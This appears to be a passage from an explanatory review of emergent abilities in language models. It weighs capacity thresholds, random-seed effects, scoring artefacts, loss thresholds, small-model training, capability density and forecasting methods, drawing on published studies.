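The lottery explanation accounts for both effects. Suppose, as an invented example, that each head has a 0.1% chance of finding the right pattern in every 1,000 steps, and that one head is enough for the skill. A model with 4 heads takes 250,000 steps on average to gain the skill, and one with 16 heads takes 62,500. If training stops after 143,000 steps, as it does for Pythia, 44% of the smaller models and 90% of the larger ones will have the skill. Real training is less random than this because attention can improve gradually during a plateau. Copying also requires more than one head.

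Limited capacity could still contribute to the failures. Zhao and colleagues suggest that skills compete for capacity in smaller models and that the seed influences which ones a model learns. This would fit the interference from common tasks that Huang and colleagues describe. A Pythia model that failed to copy might have learned some other rare skill instead.

### When every small network fails

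A lack of expressive capacity could still explain why no small network learns some harder skills. On the addition task, Zhao and colleagues found that none of the smallest networks could handle the longer sums. When the researchers varied the width, highly successful networks appeared suddenly at two heads per layer. When they varied the depth, such networks appeared at three layers. They call these sizes the minimum capacity for the task, though most networks succeeded only at larger sizes. The minimum depth is less certain than the minimum width, because the paper's appendix lists two-layer networks among those whose scores split most clearly into two groups.

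On the counting task, one-layer networks of every width tested were almost perfect on sequences of the length they had trained on but failed on longer ones. This suggests a limit on what one layer can represent, but failed runs can't prove it. If each run had a 1% chance of success, 200 runs would all fail 13% of the time. With ten seeds per size, as in the Pythia study, a skill with a 20% chance of appearing in each run would be missing from all ten 11% of the time. More seeds and longer training can reveal a rare success, but establishing a limit would require a proof that no setting of the weights works.

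Researchers could also help the small network find a solution. *Why Language Model Capabilities Emerge Randomly* leaves open whether small models are limited by what they can express or by how efficiently they learn. It proposes training a larger model first, then teaching its attention patterns to the heads of a smaller one.

If the small model kept the skill after this help ended, it must have been able to represent the skill all along but had difficulty finding the pattern. If it could not reproduce the patterns even under direct training, a lack of capacity would become more likely, though a small model might also solve the task with different patterns.

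In experiments on the linear map, Baherwani and colleagues added a bias towards the right bits to every head. Networks then solved even the version with eight relevant bits per output in under 1,000 steps, whereas unaided networks made almost no progress in 10,000. This shows that the rest of the network could solve the task when the heads were given the right pattern, but not that the heads could have produced that pattern themselves. A stricter test would remove the bias after training and check whether the network could still solve the task or relearn it quickly.

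## Do the jumps in language models survive a change of scoring?

Many of the scores that jump in language models give no credit for a nearly correct answer. In tests of GPT-3's addition, a sum with one wrong digit counted the same as nonsense. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argue in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that such scores can make steady progress look abrupt.

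### How exact scoring can produce a jump

Suppose a model gets each token of an answer right with probability p, and its errors are independent. The probability that it gets all L tokens right is

p^L

For a ten-token answer, a per-token accuracy of 0.80 gives 11% exact answers, and 0.95 gives 60%. The average number of wrong tokens is L(1 − p), where L is the answer length in tokens and p is the per-token accuracy. This average changes much more evenly than the percentage of exact answers as p rises.

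| Per-token accuracy | Exact ten-token answers | Average number of wrong tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.1% | 5 |
| 0.65 | 1.3% | 3.5 |
| 0.80 | 11% | 2 |
| 0.95 | 60% | 0.5 |

A small test makes the rise look even more abrupt. A model with a per-token accuracy of 0.50 gives an exact answer to about one question in 1,000, so it scores zero on a 100-question test about 91% of the time. The model then seems to lack the skill, even though half of its tokens are right.

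Multiple-choice tests have a similar effect. A model usually gets a point if it gives the right option the highest probability. If there are four options and the three wrong ones are equally likely, raising the probability of the right one from 24% to 28% changes the score on that question from 0 to 1.

This argument depends on p rising smoothly with size. A smooth average loss does not guarantee this for a particular skill, so it has to be tested experimentally.

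### Scoring the same answers again

Schaeffer and colleagues tested four GPT-3 models with 350 million to 175 billion parameters. The models multiplied two-digit numbers and added four-digit numbers after seeing two solved examples. When only exact answers counted, performance on answers of four or five digits rose sharply with size. They then scored the same answers by token edit distance, the number of tokens one would have to add, delete or replace to correct an answer. By this measure, performance improved steadily with size. Testing on more problems showed that even the smallest model scored above chance on exact answers.

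Four model sizes are too few to show that the improvement was smooth. The largest model had 26 times as many parameters as the second largest, so a jump between those two sizes could look like steady progress.

The jump in GPT-3's two-digit addition is also hard to explain by exact scoring alone. If the share of exact answers is e^(−ℓ), where ℓ is the total loss on the answer, the rise from 11.9% to 55.5% between 6.7 and 13 billion parameters requires ℓ to fall by 72%, but the size term in the Chinchilla formula falls by only about 20% over the same range. The loss on these sums may have fallen much faster than the average loss. Chance could also have contributed. So could always choosing the most probable answer, because a small change in probabilities can then switch the answer from wrong to right.

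For other models, Schaeffer and colleagues relied on published results from BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 language tasks. In a hand-compiled list of emergent abilities, claimed cases appeared under only 4 of BIG-Bench's 39 preferred metrics. Two of these, exact string match and multiple-choice grade, accounted for more than 92% of the cases. This figure doesn't measure how many of the claimed jumps disappear under a different metric.

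The researchers also searched for jumps automatically by dividing the total gain by the median change between neighbouring model sizes. They found jumps on at most 5 of the 39 metrics. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* questions this criterion with an invented example of four models that score 5%, 10%, 20% and 90%. The total gain is 85 points and the median change is 10, so the ratio is 8.5. This is below the threshold for a jump, even though the score rises by 70 points between the last two models.

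The most direct test on BIG-Bench used LaMDA, a family of Google models. LaMDA's multiple-choice grade jumped on some tasks, but the jumps disappeared when Schaeffer and colleagues rescored those tasks with the Brier score, which measures the squared error of the probabilities a model gives to the options.

Schaeffer and colleagues also created jumps on purpose. Small networks that compress and rebuild photographs made steadily smaller errors as they grew. When the researchers counted a photograph as rebuilt only if its error was below a chosen cutoff, the same networks seemed to gain the ability suddenly. This shows that scoring can create a jump, but not that it created the jumps in language models. The researchers claim only that some reported emergent abilities are mirages.

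Explaining a jump that comes entirely from scoring doesn't require a size threshold. The smaller model already has a weaker form of the skill, and adding parameters gradually reduces errors. Capacity may still affect how quickly errors decrease, but nothing special happens inside the model at the size where the score jumps.

### When partial credit is misleading

*Emergent abilities and grokking*, a post on the blog Windows on Theory, accepts this mathematics but argues that not all emergent abilities are mirages. It compares a model to an athlete whose jumps get steadily higher with training, but whose chance of clearing a one-metre hurdle rises sharply. Many reasoning tasks require a series of correct steps, and one mistake can ruin everything that follows. If each step is right 99% of the time, a 100-step argument is entirely right 37% of the time. Raising the accuracy of each step to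 99.9% increases that to 90%.

The gain is therefore real for someone who needs the whole answer, but it does not support the capacity explanation, because it can come from steady improvement in each step. The post adds that people often do not know how to divide a task into steps until they have solved it, so they may not be able to predict the gain even if they can predict the model's loss.

Wei and colleagues had already found that, on six BIG-Bench tasks, the loss on the right answers fell even in small models whose scores were close to chance. They note that this does not explain why the scores jump or predict the model size at which they will jump.

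Partial credit can also reward something other than the skill being tested. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with the Brier score, where lower is better, on four-option questions. If each letter is correct equally often, a model that always puts all its probability on A averages 1.5. Always giving each option 25% halves the score to 0.75, even though neither model has learned anything about the questions.

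Du and colleagues therefore count only scores below 0.75 as real progress. They argue that on the re-scored LaMDA tasks, only the largest model did better than guessing, so the smooth curves may hide a point where the skill begins. Their argument depends on the assumption that Schaeffer and colleagues divided each Brier score by the number of options.

### A threshold in the loss

Du and colleagues also looked for jumps in their own models, measuring progress by pretraining loss instead of size. They trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on 2.5 to 3 trillion tokens of English and Chinese text, and tested them about every 43 billion tokens. They also trained 28 smaller models, with 300 million to 6 billion parameters, on 33 to 500 billion tokens each. All the models used the same mixture of text, tokenizer and basic architecture.

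Models with the same loss had about the same scores on 12 tests, regardless of size or how long they had trained. Scores improved from the start on eight of the tests, including trivia questions and reading comprehension. The other four were MMLU and its Chinese counterpart C-Eval, which contain exam questions, and English and Chinese versions of GSM8K, which contains math word problems. Models of all three larger sizes stayed at chance on these four tests until their loss fell to about 2.2.

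Du and colleagues still found the threshold when they scored MMLU and C-Eval by the Brier score or by the probability of the right answer, so all-or-nothing scoring cannot explain it. The threshold marks where improvement begins. Once the loss was below 2.2, scores rose gradually rather than leaping to a high level.

For a fixed amount of training data, a loss threshold implies a size threshold. Du and colleagues derive it from a scaling law, and in the notation of the Chinchilla formula it is

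N = (A / (η − L₀ − B/D^β))^(1/α)

where η is the loss at which the skill begins. The table uses the original Chinchilla constants and η = 2.2.

| Training tokens | Smallest model that reaches a loss of 2.2 |
|---|---|
| 100 billion | 8.9 billion parameters |
| 300 billion | 2.5 billion |
| 1 trillion | 1.2 billion |
| 10 trillion | 620 million |
| Unlimited | 340 million |

These sizes are only illustrative, because loss values depend on the text and the tokenizer. In the experiments, models with 6 billion parameters still scored near chance on the four tests after 250 billion tokens. But the table shows that either more parameters or more training data can bring a model to the required loss. Capacity sets a strict limit only in the last row, where smaller models can never reach that loss. Even there, the limit applies to the average loss over all text, so a smaller model might still be able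 to represent the skill.

Models with equal loss don't always have equal skill, so size may have an effect of its own. On the rare comparison task that Huang and colleagues studied, smaller models did worse than larger ones with the same loss on ordinary text. The tests that Du and colleagues used may depend mostly on patterns common enough for all their models to learn. The models they followed past the threshold were also fairly large, with at least 1.5 billion parameters.

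### How often do scores follow a smooth law?

*Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined 46 tests from an earlier scaling study. On 18 of them (39%), scores improved smoothly and predictably as the pretraining loss fell. On the others, scores got worse, changed direction, fluctuated widely, had no clear trend or followed an S-shaped "breakthrough" curve. Only the last pattern resembles a sudden gain, so the remaining 61% is not an estimate of how common jumps are.

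The pattern also depended on how researchers ran the test. On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, scores rose and fell in one set of models but improved smoothly in another. The two studies used different architectures, question formats and numbers of answer options, so the shape of a curve in a single study is weak evidence about capacity.

Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues identify one source of irregularity in multiple-choice scores in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024). They studied five model families on 12 tests and measured how closely the score on each question followed training computation. On ARC Challenge, a set of science questions, the log-probability of the right answer correlated with computation at above 0.75 for about 90% of questions. When they rescaled the probabilities of the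 available options to add up to 1, this share fell to 40%. Converting the probabilities to right-or-wrong scores weakened the relationship further.

The wrong options cause the first drop. Suppose the probability of the right answer rises from 10% to 20%, while the probability of a wrong answer rises from 5% to 30%. The model now chooses the wrong answer, even though it gives the right one a higher probability than before. The Brier score doesn't avoid this problem, because it also depends on the wrong options. A continuous score can therefore change irregularly even when the probability of the right answer rises steadily.

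More detailed data can make scores easier to predict. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) trained a network to predict a model's future accuracy from its past accuracy and its losses on individual tokens. The network's average error on 66 tasks was 1.99%, compared with 3.56% for a scaling law based on an S-shaped curve. This suggests that scores seem unpredictable partly because forecasts reduce a model's progress to one average loss and assume that every task follows the same type of curve.

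### Phase transitions in small models

Hong and Hong (2025), in *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models*, looked for sudden changes in a model small enough to study closely. They trained a model with 3.6 million parameters to predict Shakespeare's text one character at a time, and tracked the average length of the words it produced, the numbers of correct and incorrect words, and statistics describing how the word counts varied. Several of these measures changed abruptly at about the same point early in training, while the loss curves showed no such change.

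Hong and Hong chose these measures to avoid the arbitrary cutoffs that Schaeffer and colleagues had criticised. But counting a word as correct only if every letter is right is also all-or-nothing. If each letter independently has a 0.80 probability of being right, a model gets 33% of five-letter words right, and at 0.95 it gets 77%. The scoring explanation predicts a smooth loss combined with an abrupt rise in correct words. The study also covers only one model size, so it can show a jump over training but not a size threshold.

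*Phase-Transitional Scaling* reports that an S-shaped curve fitted the data in 47 of 48 comparisons across 12 capabilities, and interprets the curve as a phase transition. The shape alone does not establish a phase transition, because exact-match scoring can also produce an S-shaped curve when the loss on each token falls smoothly.

### What would point to capacity?

Evidence that capacity explains the jumps would be stronger if a continuous score jumped as model size increased, among models trained on the same data with many seeds at each size. A continuous score would rule out a jump produced only by the scoring method. Using the same data would rule out a change in the training text as the cause, and repeated runs would show whether one lucky or unlucky seed had produced the jump. Researchers would also have to check that the smaller models did not gain the skill with longer training.

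Metric choice does not explain every sudden change. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the inner workings of AI systems, points to sharp transitions in continuous scores, losses on single examples and internal representations. Many of these transitions occur during training. Among the jumps that occur as model size increases, the Pythia tokens whose loss fell abruptly at one size meet the first two conditions, but each size had only one run.

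The addition experiment by Zhao and colleagues comes closest to meeting all three conditions. Its results mainly show that larger networks were more likely to succeed, but the failure of all the smallest networks could reflect a capacity limit.

Even a well-repeated comparison can favour larger models if the researchers have not tuned the smaller ones properly. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, trained models with 4 to 268 million parameters, using many random combinations of training settings, such as the learning rate. At 4 million parameters, 7.9% of the combinations brought the loss within 0.1 bits per character of the best achievable value, compared with 28.1% at 134 million. A researcher who tries four random combinations at each size therefore has a 28% chance of finding a good one at 4 million parameters and a 73% chance at 134 million. The larger model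 may then seem to have a skill that the smaller one lacks, when the smaller one only needed better settings.

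## Is the threshold a fixed number of parameters?

If a skill needs a fixed number of parameters, no change in training should let a smaller network learn it. But Wei and colleagues wrote that better data, new architectures or improved training might later let smaller models gain an emergent ability. This has since happened for several skills, though some thresholds have moved much further than others.

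### Very small models on simple text

Language models with about 125 million parameters, trained on ordinary web text, can rarely write more than a few coherent words. In *TinyStories*, Eldan and Li (2023) tested whether English itself is too hard for such small models or whether web text covers too much. They had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 write short stories using only words that a three- or four-year-old would understand. To vary the stories, they included in each request a verb, a noun and an adjective drawn at random from about 1,500 words.

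Eldan and Li trained models with 1 million to 80 million parameters on these stories. The models then continued about 50 new story openings, and GPT-4 graded the results out of ten. The four small models in the table have eight layers each and differ in width.

| Model | Grammar | Consistency with the opening | Creativity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million parameters | 6.14 | 4.45 | 4.68 |
| 2.5 million | 7.23 | 7.10 | 5.97 |
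| 8.3 million | 7.72 | 8.02 | 6.54 |
| 28 million | 8.34 | 8.95 | 6.85 |
| GPT-2, 774 million | 6.43 | 6.04 | 4.30 |
| GPT-4 | 8.75 | 9.93 | 8.21 |

The 2.5-million-parameter model beat a GPT-2 model about 300 times its size on all three scores. The comparison favours the small models because the openings resemble their training stories, which the grader helped write. But the gap is large, so a network evidently needs far fewer than 125 million parameters to write a coherent story of this kind.

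Even on this simple text, some gains came at particular sizes. Consistency rose most between the two smallest models in the table, with widths of 64 and 128. In two-layer models it rose more gradually, from 2.41 to 4.75 to 7.20 at widths of 64, 128 and 256. The shape of the network also mattered. A single-layer model with 21 million parameters scored 6.09 for following instructions, while the eight-layer model with 8.3 million scored 7.92. Even with the data fixed, the parameter count alone does not determine whether a model has a skill.

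The smallest models still had clear gaps. The 1-million-parameter model failed every prompt that tested a common-sense fact. In a story where a girl asks Alice and Jack their names, the 2.5-million-parameter model had Alice answer that her name was Daisy. Even the largest models trained on the stories scored well below GPT-4 for creativity.

Muckatira, Deshpande and colleagues (2024), in *Emergent Abilities in Reduced-Scale Generative Language Models*, used natural text instead of stories generated by a larger model. They filtered a large collection of web pages and books, keeping passages made up almost entirely of words from a list of 21,036 found in speech to children. A model with 165 million parameters, trained on 22 billion tokens of this text, averaged 64% on eight tests filtered in the same way, where guessing would give about 45%. A Pythia model with 1 billion parameters, trained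 on unfiltered text, averaged 62% on the same questions.

The small model's lead depends on one test, RTE, which measures how well a model can tell whether one statement follows from another. The small model scored 79% on RTE and the Pythia model 50%. Without RTE, the small model averages 62% and the Pythia model 63%. The published scores on the filtered RTE questions are all consistent with a test of only 14 questions, so the difference may be due to chance. The safer conclusion is that the small model roughly matched a model six times its size on simple language.

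The model did not gain every skill of larger models. Its average on seven of the tests fell from 62% to 54% when four solved examples were added to the prompt. Muckatira and colleagues suspect that learning from such examples (few-shot learning) and chain-of-thought reasoning, in which a model writes out intermediate steps, require larger models even in simple language.

These results fit the idea that skills compete for capacity. Removing rare words and topics frees capacity for everything else, much as raising a task's frequency in the training data does. But the threshold also falls because simpler text makes the skill itself easier. Continuing a children's story takes less knowledge than continuing a news report.

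### Falling sizes for the same score

The size needed for a given score has also fallen on tests that nobody simplified. Xiao, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *Densing Law of LLMs*, measured this with a quantity they call capability density:

ρ = N_eff / N

N is a model's actual parameter count, and N_eff is the number of parameters a reference model would need to get the same score. A density of 2 means the model does as well as a reference model twice its size.

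To find N_eff, Xiao and colleagues trained small reference models with 5 million to 800 million parameters and fitted a scaling law to their loss on the test answers. Most of these models were too weak to score above chance, so the researchers used stronger models to fit an S-shaped curve relating loss to score. They could then convert any model's score to a loss, and use the scaling law to find the size at which a reference model trained on 1 trillion tokens would reach that loss.

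"Densing Law of LLMs" measured the density, or capability per parameter, of 29 open models released since early 2023, using five tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and programming. The highest density doubled about every 95 days. At that rate, a score that requires 70 billion parameters would require about 5 billion a year later.

Xiao and colleagues attribute much of the increase to more and better training data. The first Llama models were trained on up to 1.4 trillion tokens, and Llama 3 on 15 trillion. According to the original Chinchilla formula, a model with 65 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens has the same loss as one with about 9.5 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens. More data could therefore cut the required size by a factor of about seven without any improvement in data quality, architecture or training method.

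Puri (2026), in *Small models, big threats*, analysed more than 5,000 open models on a public leaderboard and found that the model size needed to average 35% on six tests fell about tenfold in a year, or by half every 110 days.

The number of parameters needed has fallen much more slowly for knowledge than for mathematics. In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) used data from 2022 to 2026 to estimate the score that only the best 2% of models of a given size exceed. For models with 13 billion parameters, this estimate rose from 3% to 94% on the hardest competition problems in MATH, but only from 15% to 52% on MMLU-Pro, which depends more on knowledge.

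A likely reason is post-training, the training that follows text prediction, such as practice in following instructions. Before post-training, models were already close to the best attainable scores on MMLU-Pro but far below them on MATH. Post-training adds no parameters, so the number of parameters had not prevented the models from solving the MATH problems.

Contaminated tests could make the decline look faster than it is. If a newer model has trained on the test questions, or on material written to resemble them, it scores higher without gaining the skill the test is supposed to measure. Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that this inflates some of their densities, and Puri also warns about overfitting to benchmarks.

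Zhang and colleagues looked for contamination in AIME 2025, a mathematics contest held in February 2025. They used each model's score on an older test, MATH-500, to predict its AIME score, then checked whether models released after the contest did better than predicted. Among 90 models, the later ones did slightly better, but the difference could easily be chance (p = 0.15). The method cannot detect contamination of MATH-500, which is older than all the models. It therefore gives little assurance that the 94% on MATH problems, which have been public since 2021, is free of contamination.

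### What a small model can take from a larger one

In distillation, a small student model learns to reproduce the output probabilities of a larger teacher model. If the student gains a skill that a model of the same size did not learn from raw text, then size was not what kept the other model from learning it. *TinyStories* is a loose example, because its small models learned from text written by larger models rather than from those models' output probabilities.

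Xiao and colleagues compared larger models with several smaller ones made from them by distillation or by pruning, which removes less useful parts of a network. Only one of the smaller models, Gemma 2 with 9 billion parameters, had a higher density than its larger counterpart. They suggest that the others were trained too little.

A student model can have a lower density than its teacher even if distillation transferred skills. Suppose a teacher with 8 billion parameters has a density of 2 and its 1-billion-parameter student has a density of 1.5. The student still matches a reference model with 1.5 billion parameters. To isolate the effect of the teacher, researchers would have to compare the student with a model of the same size trained on raw text for just as long.

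*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) lists the models that reached about 15% on MMLU-Pro with the least training computation. This is a low bar, since guessing among ten options gives 10%. The computation fell about fiftyfold, from 10^23.1 operations for Google's Flan-UL2 to 10^21.4 for Nvidia's Minitron 4B. Nvidia makes its Minitron models by pruning and distilling larger ones. The lower figure is only enough to train 4 billion parameters on about 100 billion tokens, so it probably leaves out the computation used to train the larger model.

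Muckatira and colleagues cite research in which small models trained on a larger model's answers copied its style but not its reasoning. Overall, the evidence supports the claim that some small models can hold skills they did not learn from raw text, but it does not show that they can hold every skill the larger models have.

### Forecasting when a skill will appear

In the 2023 interview *Dario Amodei (Anthropic CEO)*, the chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that the average loss is "super predictable" but "specific abilities are actually very hard to predict". Amodei compared this to weather, where averages are much easier to forecast than a particular day. He also said that the probability of a correct sum can climb from one in a million to one in a thousand long before the model gives the right answer.

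In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024) tried to forecast when a skill would appear, using only models that did not yet have it. They fine-tuned these models, which means they continued training them on examples of one task. Fine-tuned models rose above chance at a higher pretraining loss than models given only a few examples in the prompt, so fine-tuning let weaker models show the skill. More fine-tuning examples increased this effect.

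They described the score with a line that is flat until the skill appears and then slopes upwards:

score = s·max(E − L, 0) + c

L is the model's pretraining loss, E is the loss at which the skill appears, c is the score before that point, and s is the slope after it. E depends on the number of fine-tuning examples, n:

E(n) = k(log n)^a + C

The researchers fitted k, a and C to models fine-tuned on different amounts of data, then set n to the number of examples in a few-shot prompt. Suppose k is 0.05, a is 1, C is 1.7 and the logarithm is natural. The skill then appears at a loss of 2.05 after fine-tuning on 1,000 examples and 1.93 after fine-tuning on 100. With five examples in the prompt and no fine-tuning, the predicted loss is 1.78.

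Snell and colleagues tested the method on OpenLLaMA models and four tests. They fitted the curve using checkpoints of a model with 3 billion parameters, and used models with 7 and 13 billion to find where each skill really appeared. All four forecasts were within 0.1 of the true loss. By leaving out later checkpoints, the researchers measured how far ahead the method worked:

| Test | Subject | Extra training computation predicted ahead |
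|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Exam questions | 4.3 times |
| GSM8K | Maths word problems | 3.9 times |
| CoLA | Grammatical acceptability | 2.3 times |
| CommonsenseQA | Everyday knowledge | 1.9 times |

This is progress on the problem Amodei described, but the forecasts cover a short range. If developers raise parameters and data in equal proportion, four times the computation allows only twice the parameters. An error of 0.1 also corresponds to a large difference in model size. In the original Chinchilla formula, the size term is 0.24 for 3 billion parameters and 0.15 for 13 billion, so the allowed error is about as large as the difference in that term between the smallest and largest models in the study. Many of the forecasts were considerably more accurate.

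No Llama 2 model, including the largest with 70 billion parameters, solved more than 0.16% of the programming problems in a test called APPS. The researchers also predicted that a larger model trained on the same data would gain this skill at about 325 billion parameters, with a range of 250 to 500 billion, but they could not check this.

The threshold depends on the training data. When Snell and colleagues compared two OpenLLaMA series trained on different text, the second series gained the skills tested by MMLU and CommonsenseQA at a higher loss on a shared sample of text. Their forecasting method correctly predicted which series would improve first on MMLU. A forecast of this kind therefore gives the threshold for one training mixture, not a permanent size requirement for the skill.

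Zhang and colleagues later used the computation spent on pretraining to forecast the best scores developers could reach after post-training. They fitted S-shaped curves to older models and checked them against newer ones. On four of six tests, the share of newer models below the predicted limit was within 2 percentage points of the intended 98%. On MATH, newer models repeatedly exceeded the limit, so a forecast based on computation missed the improvement from better methods.

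### Why recent jumps do not settle the matter

Scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark rose very quickly in 2026, after the best AI systems scored below 1% at its release in March. The ARC Prize Foundation designed it to test how well AI systems handle unfamiliar interactive environments. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the foundation's technical report, lists exploration, planning, memory and working out a goal among the skills the benchmark requires.

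We cannot tell how much model size contributed to this rise, because the developers of the leading closed models do not publish parameter counts. They also changed training data, post-training and tools between releases, so we could not isolate the effect of size even if they published the counts.

The test harness, the software that connects a model to the test, can also change the score. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the foundation's paper on the benchmark, cites Arcgentica, a harness made specifically for this test. If the same model scores differently with a different harness, its size cannot explain the difference.

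### Is there a minimum size?

If any network passes with a given dataset, training method and passing score, there must be a smallest size that passes. A defender of the capacity explanation can still call this size a threshold, even if it changes with those conditions. But its existence does not show that limited capacity is why smaller networks fail, since their training might be too short or get stuck. The score also need not jump at the smallest passing size.

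The defence is stronger if the threshold means the size of the smallest network that could have the skill under at least one setting of its weights. Better data and training can bring the observed threshold closer to this minimum but never below it. Some minimum must exist, because the required size cannot keep shrinking forever. If it halved every 95 days, a skill that takes 7 billion parameters today would take only about 11,000 in five years.

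Proving that a capability requires a minimum number of parameters takes an argument that covers all possible weights. Researchers can make this argument for facts that a model cannot infer from other knowledge, because those facts take up storage.

*Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) uses this idea to estimate model sizes. If a founding year could be any of about 500 years, storing it takes about 9 bits, so storing a million unrelated founding years takes about 9 million bits. Measured storage capacities range from about 2 to 3.6 bits per parameter, so a model needs roughly 2.5 to 4.5 million parameters for these years alone. A better training method might raise the measured capacity, which would lower this minimum.

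To test the link between factual knowledge and model size, Li wrote 1,400 questions about facts ranging from well known to very obscure. Across 93 open models with 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters, the logarithm of the parameter count explained 91% of the variation in scores. Newer models showed no clear advantage over older ones of the same size. Their scores rose by 0.13 percentage points a month, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero, while Li calculates that the densing law would predict 1.29.

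This is the best evidence that some size requirements have barely changed, although it comes from a single-author preprint. The choice of questions may also exaggerate the link with size. Li dropped questions that a more capable reference model got wrong and a less capable one got right, which removes some of the evidence against the link. Estimates based on the relation also have a margin of error of about a factor of three in either direction.

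Li also found that the relevant number of parameters depends on the architecture. In a mixture-of-experts model, only some of the parameters are active for each token. The total number predicted factual knowledge better than the active number, explaining 67% of the variation compared with 41%. This makes sense because a parameter can store information even when it is inactive.

The storage argument implies a minimum number of parameters for a large collection of facts, but almost no minimum for a single fact. A founding year needs only a few parameters, so even a very small model has room for it. Whether the model learns it depends on what else is in the training data. The argument is even less useful for skills such as addition, where a short rule can replace a long list of answers.
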